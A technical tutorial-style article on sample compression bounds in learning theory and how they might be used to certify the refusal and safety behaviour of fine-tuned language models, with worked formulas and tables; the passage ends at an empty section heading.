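# Sample compression bounds and the certification of learned safety behaviour

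## What a statistical guarantee on a safety behaviour says

A sample compression bound is a result from statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from data will keep working on new data. It puts an upper limit on how often a learned system will fail on new cases, provided the system could be rebuilt from a small part of its training data. The limit depends on how many examples the rebuilding needs and how many are in the full training set. The number of parameters in the system does not affect it. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986, and other researchers have since extended it to neural networks and to controllers for physical systems. Whether it can certify the safety training of a language model is much less settled.

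Suppose a company runs an assistant built on a language model. It takes N = 10,000 requests from its traffic, pays people to mark each one "answer" or "refuse", and trains the model on these labelled requests. Before releasing the model, the company wants to state how often it will mishandle a new request.

The company first has to decide what counts as mishandling. A *safety property* is a yes-or-no test of the system's behaviour on one case. Here the model passes if it answers a request marked "answer" and refuses one marked "refuse". Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, call whoever or whatever runs the test an oracle, and allow it to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics is the same for any oracle, but the guarantee concerns the oracle's verdicts. If a classifier overlooks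 some kind of harm, the true rate of harmful answers may exceed the bound.

The *risk* is the probability that the system fails the safety property on a new case from the same distribution as the data. The company can't calculate the risk because nobody knows the distribution. It can measure the share of failures on a sample, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the empirical error in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A guarantee lets the company draw a conclusion about the risk from the empirical error.

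That step assumes that the cases are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) describes independence as the only unverifiable assumption he makes. He gives the example of weather data, where consecutive days are not independent but well-separated days nearly are. The same problem arises when the assistant refuses a request and the user rewords it five times, which adds five rows to the data but fewer than five independent cases. The distribution can have any shape, and the company need not know it. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) call such guarantees "distribution-free" in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*.

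### Reading a certificate

A *certificate* is an upper bound on the risk that holds with a stated confidence over the draw of the data. Here is one that the company could get by testing the finished model on 1,000 further requests and seeing no failures:

> With 99% confidence, the risk is at most 0.46%.

We drew 1,000 requests at random and used the test results to calculate a bound on how often the model mishandles requests. Our method gives a false bound for at most one in a hundred such draws. Unless ours was one of those, the model mishandles on average no more than 46 of every 10,000 requests from this source.

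The one in a hundred is the *confidence parameter*, δ = 0.01, the allowed probability that the data were unrepresentative enough to make the certificate false. It is not the probability that this model is unsafe. The model's risk is a fixed number, so the certificate is either true or false, and the randomness comes from which requests were sampled for the test.

The certificate does not guarantee the model's behaviour on any single request. A risk of 0.46% means about 4,600 failures in a million requests, and those failures may be concentrated on one topic. If one request in 500 concerns a particular poison, the model could fail on every one of those requests and the certificate would still be true.

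The bound also depends on which requests count towards the risk. If only 5% of the traffic is harmful, a model with an overall risk of 0.46% could still comply with about 9% of the harmful requests. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies guardrails, which are models that screen what goes into or comes out of another model. It defines the risk as the missed-attack rate, so only malicious inputs count. If the company did the same, only about 50 of its 1,000 test requests would count, and 50 cases without a failure give a bound of 8.8%. Jawad and colleagues also caution that a change in the mix of attacks, in the users or in the underlying model can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover an attacker who adapts.

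A certificate can be true but uninformative. A *vacuous bound* is no tighter than what was known without data, such as "the risk is at most 100%". *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives a recent example. Its judges are language models trained to decide whether answers are safe, using BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled prompt–response pairs. With a standard *adapter* (a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model), the bound was 1.000. The judges got fewer than a quarter of the test cases wrong, so the bound was far too loose.

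### Why a perfect training score proves little

The score on the 10,000 training requests would be the easiest number to report, but even a perfect score is weak evidence that the model will handle new requests correctly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using image classifiers. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks with otherwise unchanged settings. One network, Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training data and 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, it again reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test pictures, 76 points higher.

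Language models have room to do the same. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives about 2 bits per adapter parameter for an adapter on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, about 5,000 adapter parameters could store ten thousand yes-or-no labels, which contain at most 10,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter that Lamb and colleagues put on a one-billion-parameter model has roughly 700,000 parameters. This comparison is rough because both capacity estimates come from random sequences, but the margin is large.

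The company's model may not have memorised its labels, since Inception generalised well enough when its labels were real. But nobody can tell from the training score alone whether a model has memorised or generalised. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, any number of rules will always fit the given data perfectly and behave differently on unseen cases. In statistical terms, once the choice of model depends on a dataset, the error on that dataset is a biased estimate of the risk (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026, *Bound to Disagree*). This applies to the company's model because training selected it for doing well on these 10,000 requests.

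### The held-out test bound

The usual remedy is to test on cases that training never touched. Say the company has m of them and the model passes them all. If the risk were p, the probability of m passes in a row would be (1 − p)^m, and this falls below δ as soon as p exceeds 1 − δ^(1/m). A model with a higher risk than that would produce a clean test less than a fraction δ of the time. So, with confidence 1 − δ,

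risk ≤ 1 − δ^(1/m).

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this gives the 0.46% above. Langford offers ln(1/δ)/m as an approximation that needs no computer. Under this approximation, doubling the number of test cases halves the bound, and raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million only triples it, to about 1.4%. No finite test brings the bound to zero. Langford criticises the habit of reporting an average plus or minus two standard deviations partly because that interval has zero width when the test shows no errors.

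If the model fails k of the m cases, the bound is the largest p at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ. It solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m−j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. Statisticians know the solution as the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, after a paper of 1934, and a computer finds it at once. With 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.01 it gives:

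| Failures observed | Observed rate | Certified risk at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The exact calculation is worth using because a common shortcut, adding √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed rate, gives 4.8% for a clean test of 1,000 cases, ten times the exact figure.

What the formula's result means depends on what counts as a case. Nazeri and colleagues count each answer to a single fixed prompt as a case, so the chance comes from the model's random choice of words. In their worked example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting for how random those choices are) and four at 1.0. A certificate therefore applies to a model together with its settings. Nazeri and colleagues also split δ between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit for a test of 1,000 cases with no failures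 from 0.46% to 0.53%.

The company must also settle on its model before it looks at the test results. If it tries 20 candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, some of the apparent success is luck, and the bound has to allow for it. In one of their procedures, Jawad and colleagues choose among 20 candidate instructions for a guardrail and correct for this by dividing δ by 20. The same correction would raise the bound for the company's clean test to 0.76%. The correction seems to work. In their experiments on prompt injection (malicious instructions placed in the text that a model reads), every guardrail that this procedure certified stayed within its target on separate test data, though the targets were loose, allowing 10, 20 or 30% of attacks through. In four of twelve settings, the procedure could not certify any guardrail.

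The held-out bound uses up labelled data that could have gone into training. It also depends only on the number of failures and the number of cases. Lamb and colleagues consider this a weakness, because two adapters that differ a thousandfold in complexity get the same guarantee if their held-out errors match. That is a fair objection for a researcher who wants to know why models generalise, but a company that only wants a trustworthy number has little reason to mind. Any other kind of certificate has to compete with the held-out bound.

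### Two meanings of "compression"

A guarantee computed from the training data must correct for the bias. One way is to show that the trained system has a short description. Researchers call this compression, a word they use for two different things.

A *sample compression scheme* consists of a rule for keeping a few of the N examples a system learned from and a rule for rebuilding the learned system from them. The k examples kept are the *decisive examples*, and rebuilding sometimes also needs a few extra bits, the *message*. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sample compression with a learner that takes positive and negative points on a plane and returns the smallest upright rectangle containing all the positive ones. At most four points, one for each side, determine the rectangle, so anyone can rebuild it without the rest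 of the data.

*Model compression* means describing the learned parameters in few bits. Lamb and colleagues use it to tighten their vacuous bound. Their standard adapters for BeaverTails take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe. They designed a much smaller kind, which takes 80 bits in its most compact setting on an eight-billion-parameter guardrail. Adapters of this kind lower the bound on BeaverTails from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226, but raise the error rate on the test data by 2 to 7 percentage points. The adapter descriptions contain no training examples.

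Most work on compression bounds for language models concerns model compression, and its results do not carry over to bounds based on retained examples. *Requential Coding* (2026) derives bounds on a language model's prediction loss that tighten as the code for the model gets shorter. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) relies on the principle that "compressible hypotheses generalize" and also measures compression by description length in bits.

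Cai and colleagues point out that a description in bits is a special case of a sample compression scheme, one that keeps no examples and puts everything into the message. Schemes that keep examples can describe more rules, because a fixed number of bits can single out only finitely many, while one retained example can mark a threshold anywhere on the number line.

Sample compression is attractive to people concerned with safety. The bound that Paccagnan and colleagues use depends on the number of retained examples, the size of the dataset and δ, whatever the learning algorithm. If 50 of the company's 10,000 requests were enough to rebuild its fine-tuned model, the bound would be the same for a model with a million parameters as for one with a trillion. A reviewer could also read the 50 requests and check whether each label is right and whether the requests look like the behaviour the company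 meant to teach. An 80-bit adapter is shorter, but a reviewer could not check it this way. The guarantee would come from the other 9,950 requests. Rebuilding the model does not use them, so they can serve as a test, with a correction for how the 50 were chosen.

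## How a few retained examples yield a guarantee

The learner in the earlier example returns the smallest upright rectangle around the positive points on a plane. Suppose that the positive points are exactly those inside some upright rectangle that the learner cannot see. A second person can redraw the learner's rectangle from at most four positive points: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest. Sometimes fewer are enough, because one point can be both the leftmost and the lowest.

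The redrawn rectangle correctly labels every point in the data, including those the second person never received. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives a short proof. The sides of the redrawn rectangle pass through the outermost positive points, so it contains every positive point. The hidden rectangle also contains those outermost points, so it contains the whole redrawn rectangle. Every negative point lies outside the hidden rectangle and therefore outside the redrawn one. On new points, the learner can err only by labelling a point negative when it falls in the gap between the two rectangles. A sample compression bound limits the probability that a new point falls in that gap.

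### What counts as a compression scheme

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, turned examples like this one into a general definition. The *selection rule* returns at most k of the N labelled examples and may add a message from a finite list fixed in advance. The *rebuilding rule* builds a system from only these examples and any added message. The original definition requires the rebuilt system to label all N examples correctly, but later versions tolerate errors.

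*Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) requires the rebuilding rule to be deterministic and independent of the data, but allows almost any selection rule. The theorem that Floyd and Warmuth (1995) prove in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* covers any subset that rebuilds a system consistent with all the data, whether an algorithm found the subset or a person picked it by hand.

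The size of an example does not matter either. A 2,000-word request counts as one example, and so does a point with a thousand decimal places. This is compression in an unusual sense. As Floyd and Warmuth note, we can use the four points of the rectangle to recover the label of any original point we are given, but not the original sample itself.

### From a clean test to a compression bound

The held-out test bound supplies the first half of the proof. Imagine that the company with the 10,000 requests decides, before it collects any of them, to train only on the requests in positions 1 to k. The other N − k requests then have no influence on the model and form a held-out test set. If the model's risk is greater than ε, the probability that it passes all of them is less than

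(1 − ε)^(N−k).

In reality the company selects its k examples after looking at all N, so the model rebuilt from them may get the others right by luck. That model also depends on the retained examples, which are random, so nobody can specify it in advance and then test it on the whole sample. Considering every possible selection at once solves both problems.

There are C(N, k) ways to choose k positions out of N, and each has its own model and its own test set. Call a selection misleading if its model has a risk above ε and still passes all the N − k remaining cases. For any one selection, the argument about fixed positions applies, and the probability that it is misleading is less than (1 − ε)^(N−k). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. So the probability that the data contain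 any misleading selection at all is less than

C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k).

If no selection is misleading, then the company's selection isn't, however the company arrived at it. That is the theorem of Littlestone and Warmuth. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

risk ≤ 1 − (δ / C(N, k))^(1/(N−k)).

This is the held-out bound for a clean test of N − k cases, with δ divided by the number of possible selections. The same correction divides δ by 20 to allow for a choice among 20 guardrail instructions, but here the number of selections is much larger. For a rectangle learned from 10,000 points, there are about 4 × 10^14 ways to choose four of them, and the bound at 99% confidence is 0.38%. If the learner had fixed the four positions beforehand, the bound would be 0.046%.

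The proof requires the examples to be independent, though it doesn't refer to parameters or the learning algorithm. If the company keeps one of a user's five rewordings of a request, the other four are not an independent test of the model trained on that one.

### Working out the number

The formula assumes that the company knows k in advance, and usually it finds out only when the selection ends. The remedy is to divide δ among the possible sizes. Bazinet and colleagues give size k the weight

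w(k) = 6 / (π²(k+1)²).

The weights for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to exactly 1, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Each selection of size k then gets the share δ · w(k) / C(N, k), and the shares of all selections of all sizes add up to no more than δ. For a system that makes no errors on the other examples, the bound becomes

risk ≤ 1 − exp(−T / (N − k)), where T = ln C(N, k) + ln(1/w(k)) + ln(1/δ).

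In one case from Bazinet and colleagues, a small neural network tells handwritten zeros from eights, with N = 10,597 and k = 92. The table shows the calculation for this case at δ = 0.01, next to the company's case with 50 decisive requests.

| | N = 10,597, k = 92 | N = 10,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples: ln C(N, k) | 525.1 | 311.9 |
| How many examples: ln(1/w(k)) | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Confidence: ln(1/δ) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
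| Total T | 539.3 | 324.9 |
| T / (N − k) | 0.0513 | 0.0327 |
| Bound on the risk | 5.0% | 3.2% |

In the first case, 97% of the total comes from choosing the 92 examples after seeing the data. If someone had fixed their positions beforehand, only the 4.6 for confidence would remain and the bound would be 0.044%. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million increases the bound only from 5.00% to 5.09%, whereas it triples the bound from a clean held-out test.

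The choice of weight on the size hardly matters. Bazinet and colleagues prefer w(k) to equal weights for all sizes from 0 to N, because equal weights become very small when N is large. But with 92 examples out of 10,597, equal weights would contribute slightly less than w(k), 9.3 instead of 9.6.

What matters is k. As a rough guide, ln C(N, k) is a little less than k(1 + ln(N/k)), so the price grows almost in proportion to the number of decisive examples. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01:

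| Decisive examples | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42% |
| 10 | 0.87% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 500 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

These are weak guarantees for a safety property. The company's model handled all the other 9,950 requests correctly, but the certificate allows about 320 failures in every 10,000. To lower the bound to 1% with the same 50 decisive examples, the company would need about 39,000 labelled requests.

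Part of the looseness comes from the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all misleading selections as if they never occurred together. Two selections that share 49 of their 50 examples may well produce similar models, which tend to mislead on the same data. But the general theorem has little slack in the worst case. Floyd and Warmuth point out that some learning problems have compression schemes that need about as many examples as the theorem requires. A tighter guarantee needs an extra assumption about the selection. The most useful one is that removing unselected examples doesn't change the selection. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) proves a sharper bound under this assumption.

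### What a message costs

Some systems cannot be rebuilt from examples alone. Bazinet and colleagues illustrate this with the decision stump, a classifier that compares a single measurement with a threshold. One retained example marks the threshold, but the rebuilding rule also needs a message specifying which measurement to use and which side of the threshold is positive. With 1,000 measurements, there are 2,000 possible messages.

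The only change to the proof is that the union bound now runs over every combination of a selection and a message. If there are M possible messages, Littlestone and Warmuth multiply the probability by M, which adds ln M to the total T. A message of b bits has 2^b possible values, so it adds about 0.69b. For the company's 50 requests, a message of 100 bits raises the bound from 3.2% to 3.9%, and one of 1,000 bits raises it to 9.7%. Adding one more decisive example raises the bound about as much as adding eight bits to the message.

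Littlestone and Warmuth compare keeping a training example with model compression, which encodes the whole model in the message, on the simple problem of learning a cut-off point on a line. After training on 10,000 points, storing the cut-off as a 64-bit number gives an error bound of 0.49%. Keeping the single data point that marks the cut-off lowers the bound to 0.16%, however precisely that point was measured.

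The order of the examples can also be a message. Littlestone and Warmuth show this with a shape made of several rectangles. Four points determine each rectangle, but the rebuilding rule also needs information about which four belong together, so they let the message specify an arrangement of the points. The result of training a neural network also usually depends on the order of the examples. If the company were free to use any order of its 50 requests, it would have to add ln(50!), about 148, and the bound would rise from 3.2% to 4.6%. It can avoid this increase by deciding beforehand to train on the selected requests in the order they appear in the dataset.

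The same reasoning applies to random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, which can set the initial values of an adapter or the order of the data. If the company writes down a seed before it sees the data, the seed is part of the rebuilding rule, so there is only one possible message and the company adds ln 1 = 0. If it tries 100 seeds and keeps the one with the best result on the training data, it must add ln 100, or 4.6. Even if both procedures end with the same seed and identical parameters, their certificates differ, because the second procedure picked the best of 100 results, which makes a good result by luck more likely.

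Training settings follow the same rule. For each pair of digits, Bazinet and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and dropout (the share of the network that training switches off at random), and reported the combination with the tightest bound. Counting that choice as a three-bit message would raise the 5.00% in the first example to 5.02%, so tuning a handful of settings adds little to the bound. Settings that the company tunes on separate data add nothing, since they are independent of the N examples. For the same reason, a pretrained starting model of any size adds nothing, as long as the N examples played no part in its training.

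The possible messages can have unequal shares of δ. The bound in Bazinet and colleagues lets the user give each message σ a weight P(σ), as long as the weights add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. A message then adds ln(1/P(σ)) to T. A company that expects to use its default settings could give them a weight of one half and divide the rest among the alternatives. Keeping the defaults would then add only 0.7 to T.

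### Allowing some errors

So far the rebuilt system has had to get all the other examples right, which is difficult when labels are noisy or a few requests are hard. Let f be the number of failures among the N − k examples that were not retained.

Littlestone and Warmuth handle failures by adding the f failed examples to the retained ones and using a message to mark which of the k + f examples the rebuilding rule should use. The remaining N − k − f examples are again a test with no failures. The drawback is that every failure must be retained and described.

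Laviolette, Marchand and Shah (2005), in *Margin-Sparsity Trade-Off for the Set Covering Machine*, found a tighter bound while working on a classifier that combines a few simple rules built from training examples. It uses the Clopper–Pearson limit from the held-out test, with the smaller share of δ. With confidence 1 − δ, for every selection and every message at once, the risk is at most the largest p for which

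Σ_{j=0}^{f} C(N−k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−k−j) ≥ δ · w(k) · P(σ) / C(N, k).

With f = 0 and no message, this reduces to the formula used earlier. If the company's model fails on ten of the other 9,950 requests, the bound rises from 3.2% to 3.6%. The older trick, with the same weight w(k), gives 4.0%.

Ten failures thus raise the bound about as much as eight more decisive examples. The bound can be lower if the company stops adding examples while a few failures remain. In the digit experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, the lowest bounds came about halfway through the selection. Because the theorem holds for every selection at once, the company may compute the bound at each stage and keep the lowest without further correction.

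The exact bound is awkward to compute. In the example with 92 retained images, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 10^−234, and Bazinet and colleagues avoided solving for p because they found the numerical search very unstable. The theory can also contain errors. *Revised Loss Bounds for the Set Covering Machine* (Hussain, Laviolette and colleagues, 2007) showed that a bound published in 2002, which depended on the share of positive examples in the observed data, was incorrect, and replaced it with a valid bound that uses the same information.

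### Scores instead of failures

A yes-or-no test discards information when harm comes in degrees. A moderator might instead score each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severe), and the company might want a bound on the average score for new requests. In machine learning, a number that measures how badly a system did on one case is called a *loss*.

Bazinet and colleagues extended the compression bound to losses of this kind. Let q be the average loss on the N − k other examples and p the expected loss on a new case. They compare the two with the quantity

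kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. With confidence 1 − δ, for every selection and message at once,

kl(q, p) ≤ [T + ln(1/P(σ)) + ln(2√(N−k))] / (N − k).

The bound on the expected loss is the largest p that satisfies this inequality. The proof has the same two steps as before. For a fixed selection and message, Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its expected value, replaces (1 − ε)^(N−k). A union bound then covers all selections and messages.

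The new term ln(2√(N−k)) is 5.3 in the example with 92 images, and it raises the bound only slightly, from 5.00% to 5.05%. The formula also works for plain failures, with a loss of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. It gives 3.7% for the company's ten failures, which is close to the exact 3.6% and easier to compute.

Bazinet and colleagues also give a version for losses with no upper limit, such as the error in predicting a temperature. It requires very large losses to be about as rare as under a bell curve. The company cannot check this, so the version is less suitable for certification than one for scores between 0 and 1, which has no such requirement.

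### Algorithms that already compress

Two older learning algorithms are already compression schemes. Both separate positive from negative examples with a straight line, or with a flat surface when each example has many measurements.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, goes through the examples one at a time. It changes its line only when it mislabels an example, shifting the line towards the correct answer for that example. It repeats this until it gets through all the data without a mistake. Floyd and Warmuth call such algorithms mistake-driven and show that they compress. The decisive examples are those the perceptron mislabelled at least once. The others never changed the line, so running the same algorithm on the decisive examples alone, in the same order, produces the same line.

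The number of mistakes depends on how clearly the two classes separate, measured by γ, the distance from the best separating surface to the nearest example when every example is scaled to length 1. Cai and colleagues note that the perceptron retains on the order of 1/γ² examples, even if each example has infinitely many measurements. The classical theorem on perceptron mistakes gives a limit of exactly 1/γ² for a surface through the origin. With γ = 0.1, the perceptron therefore retains at most 100 examples, and if it is trained on 10,000, it gets a bound of at most 5.6%, regardless of its number of parameters.

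The support vector machine finds the separating surface with the widest empty band on either side. The examples on the edge of the band, called support vectors, determine the surface, so deleting the other examples and retraining gives the same result. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, use the fact that d + 1 examples are enough to determine the surface when each example has d measurements and a flat surface can separate the classes perfectly. The selection of these examples is also stable, so the sharper bound applies.

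A neural network trained in the usual way has no such set of decisive examples. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on some of the data, and an example usually has some effect even when the network already labels it correctly. Removing one of the company's 10,000 requests would normally change the fine-tuned model slightly, so we can't expect to rebuild it from only 50 of them. To use a compression bound, the company has to change how it trains the model.

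## Stable selection and the tightest known bound

With 50 decisive requests out of 10,000, the general bound is 3.2%, mostly because it allows for every set of 50 requests the company might have kept. Some selection methods would make the same choice even if the examples they leave out were deleted. For these methods, the bound falls to 0.79% with the same 50 requests and the same confidence.

### What makes a selection stable

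A rule that selects examples from a dataset is *stable* if deleting any number of the unselected examples and running the rule again always gives the same selection. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti call this property *preference*. They avoid "stability" because it could suggest that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the result, which is a different property.

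The rule for the smallest rectangle is stable because the leftmost positive point is still the leftmost after other points are removed, and the same is true on the other three sides.

Support vectors are stable too. Deleting examples cannot narrow the widest empty band between the two classes, and the support vectors alone give a band of the original width. Any subset of the data that contains the support vectors therefore gives the same width and, because the widest band is unique, the same surface. When several minimal sets of examples give the same surface, an ordering fixed in advance must determine which one is selected. Campi and Garatti prove stability for the version that tolerates errors too, where the selection must also include every example inside the band or on the wrong side of it.

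The rule "keep the median" is not stable. From the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it keeps 3. If 1 and 2, which it did not select, are deleted, it keeps 4. A company that kept the most typical requests of each kind would have the same problem, since the requests it leaves out help determine which are typical. Ordinary fine-tuning is not stable either, but Pick-to-Learn, a training loop described by Paccagnan and colleagues, can make any learning algorithm stable.

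### Fewer selections to pay for

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to exploit stability. Suppose the company knows beforehand that it will keep 50 requests. Before looking at the data, it divides the 10,000 positions into 100 blocks of 100. Wherever the 50 kept requests fall, some group of 50 blocks contains them all. Because the rule is stable, running it on only the 5,000 requests in those blocks would select the same 50 and produce the same model, so the other 5,000 requests can serve as a clean test.

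The union bound now has to cover only about 10^29 ways of choosing 50 blocks out of 100, instead of about 10^135 ways of choosing 50 requests out of 10,000. The bound drops from 3.1% to 1.4%, even though the test is half as long. Hanneke and Kontorovich's *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* extends the result to systems that make errors on the training data and to selections whose size is not known in advance, for which the bound here is 1.7%.

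As the dataset grows, the general bound shrinks roughly like (k/N)·ln(N/k), and some compression schemes really do need the logarithm. Stable ones don't, and their bound shrinks like k/N. This settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974 about support vector machines. For data with d measurements that a flat surface can separate, Bousquet and colleagues proved that a support vector machine needs a number of examples proportional to

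d/ε + (1/ε)·ln(1/δ)

to bring its risk below ε with confidence 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, no learning algorithm can do better.

### When a failure would have changed the selection

Campi and Garatti derive a sharper bound in a different way. They begin by studying only the selection, not the learned system. They add one fresh case z to the small selected set T, rather than to the whole dataset, and run the selection rule on the result. The *probability of change of compression* is the probability, over the draw of z, that the rule returns something other than T.

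This probability bounds the risk if every case on which the system fails would have changed the selection. That condition holds whenever the system can be rebuilt from the selected examples and the selection includes every training example on which the system fails. Suppose that adding z leaves the selection T unchanged. Training on T and z together then gives the same system as before, because it is rebuilt from the same examples. The rule selects every example on which the system fails, and it did not select z, so the system handles z correctly.

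A stable selection rule isn't enough if the system can't be rebuilt from the data the rule keeps. Campi and Garatti give the example of a system that accepts every number up to the second largest in the data, and a selection rule that keeps only the largest. The system fails on a new number between these two, but the selection doesn't change because the largest number is still the same.

The same formula applies when a model fails on some of its training examples. Campi and Garatti add those examples to the selection, prove that the enlarged selection is still stable, and set k to its size. If the company's model has 50 decisive requests and fails on ten others, k is 60.

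A short argument shows roughly what bound to expect. Suppose we draw N + 1 requests and train a model on the first N. If the selection from all N + 1 would leave out the last request, then by stability the selection from the first N is the same, and the model handles the last request correctly. The model can therefore fail on the last request only if that request is in the selection from all N + 1. The last request is no more likely to be selected than any other, so with N = 10,000 and 50 decisive requests, the chance of failure is at most 50 in 10,001, or about 0.5%. But this is an average over possible datasets, and a certificate must hold for nearly every dataset. Bousquet and colleagues note that bounds on such averages were easy to prove and that the high-confidence version was hard.

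### The formula and its values

With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of change is at most the ε that solves

C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k) / Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k) · (1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/N.

If the rule selects all N examples, ε is 1.

The numerator is the expression from the general bound. The denominator contains the same expression for each smaller dataset size, from m = k to m = N − 1. The right side divides δ equally among N dataset sizes. The general bound requires the numerator itself to be small, but here it only has to be small compared with the denominator. For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the numerator is about 10^101 and the denominator about 10^107 at the solution, so their ratio is δ/N, or one in a million.

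The equation has no closed-form solution, but bisection solves it quickly. As ε rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls steadily from (k + 1)/(N − k) to 0, so it equals δ/N exactly once. Bisection starts at ε = 0.5. If the left side is below δ/N there, the solution is smaller and the next value to try is 0.25; otherwise it is 0.75. Twenty steps locate ε to within a millionth. The program has to work with logarithms because the number of selections has over 800 digits for k = 500.

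For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 the results are:

| Decisive examples k | Share k/N | General bound | Bound for a stable selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.051% | 0.065% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.87% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.79% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 5% | 19% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 11% |

The company's certificate therefore allows 79 failures in 10,000 requests instead of 320. To certify a risk of 1% with 50 decisive requests, the company would need about 7,900 labelled requests instead of 39,000. The bound falls from 5.0% to 1.2% for the network that distinguishes zeros from eights, which has 92 decisive images out of 10,597. The general bound is lower only when k is 0, because it reserves a larger share of δ for that case.

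Ten training failures would raise the company's bound from 0.79% to 0.91%. Trying eight combinations of training settings and keeping the best would raise it to 0.84%, if the selection is stable for each combination and the company divides δ by eight. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million would raise it to 1.0%. Campi and Garatti also give an explicit upper limit on ε that needs no bisection. It gives 1.7% in this case, and they advise against using it for real certificates.

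Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by ε^(k+1) makes it easier to interpret. It then reads

Nε · P(exactly k) = δ · P(more than k),

where P refers to the number of failures in N independent cases that each fail with probability ε. At the solution, P(more than k) is close to 1. The formula therefore looks for a failure rate so high that seeing as few as k failures would be a rare event, much as the held-out bound does. Fifty failures in a held-out test of 10,000 cases would give 0.69%, so a decisive example costs only slightly more than a failed test case.

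The count k can indicate a high risk even when a system makes no errors on its training data. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, consider a system that draws the smallest convex shape (one with no dents) around its training points and fails on any new point outside it. It never fails on its training data. If the points all come from the edge of a circle, however, practically every new point falls outside the shape, and the risk is 100%. Every training point is then a corner of the shape, so k equals N and the bound is also 100%.

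### A proof by counting

Campi and Garatti's proof uses an optimization problem with infinitely many unknowns. Paccagnan and Tirlea's *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) gives a much shorter proof that uses only counting.

Let ε_k be the bound on the probability of change when k examples are selected. Let p(k, m) be the probability that, given only the first m examples, the rule selects exactly the first k and the probability of change exceeds ε_k. These numbers form a triangle, with a row for each m from 0 to N and a column for each k up to m. The order of the examples doesn't affect which ones the rule selects, so any other k positions are as likely to be selected as the first k. The probability that the bound fails is therefore the sum of C(N, k)·p(k, N) over the row m = N, and the proof must show that this sum is at most δ.

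Within any row m, the sum of C(m, k)·p(k, m) over k is at most 1 because it is a probability. The rule makes one selection from each dataset, so all the possible selections share that total. The general bound does not use this constraint and treats each selection separately.

Stability connects the rows. Suppose the rule has selected the first k of m examples and the probability of change exceeds ε_k. When one more example arrives, the rule can keep its selection only if that example does not change it, and this happens with probability less than 1 − ε_k. Hence

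p(k, m+1) ≤ (1 − ε_k) · p(k, m).

Applying this repeatedly bounds p(k, N) by (1 − ε_k)^(N−m) · p(k, m) for every smaller dataset size m. Paccagnan and Tirlea take a weighted average of these bounds over the rows from m = k to m = N − 1. They choose the weights so that each p(k, m) is multiplied by (δ/N)·C(m, k). The sum in each row is at most 1, so each row contributes at most δ/N and the N rows together contribute at most δ. The weights in each column must add up to 1, and this requirement is the equation for ε.

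### Why stability alone cannot give a lower curve

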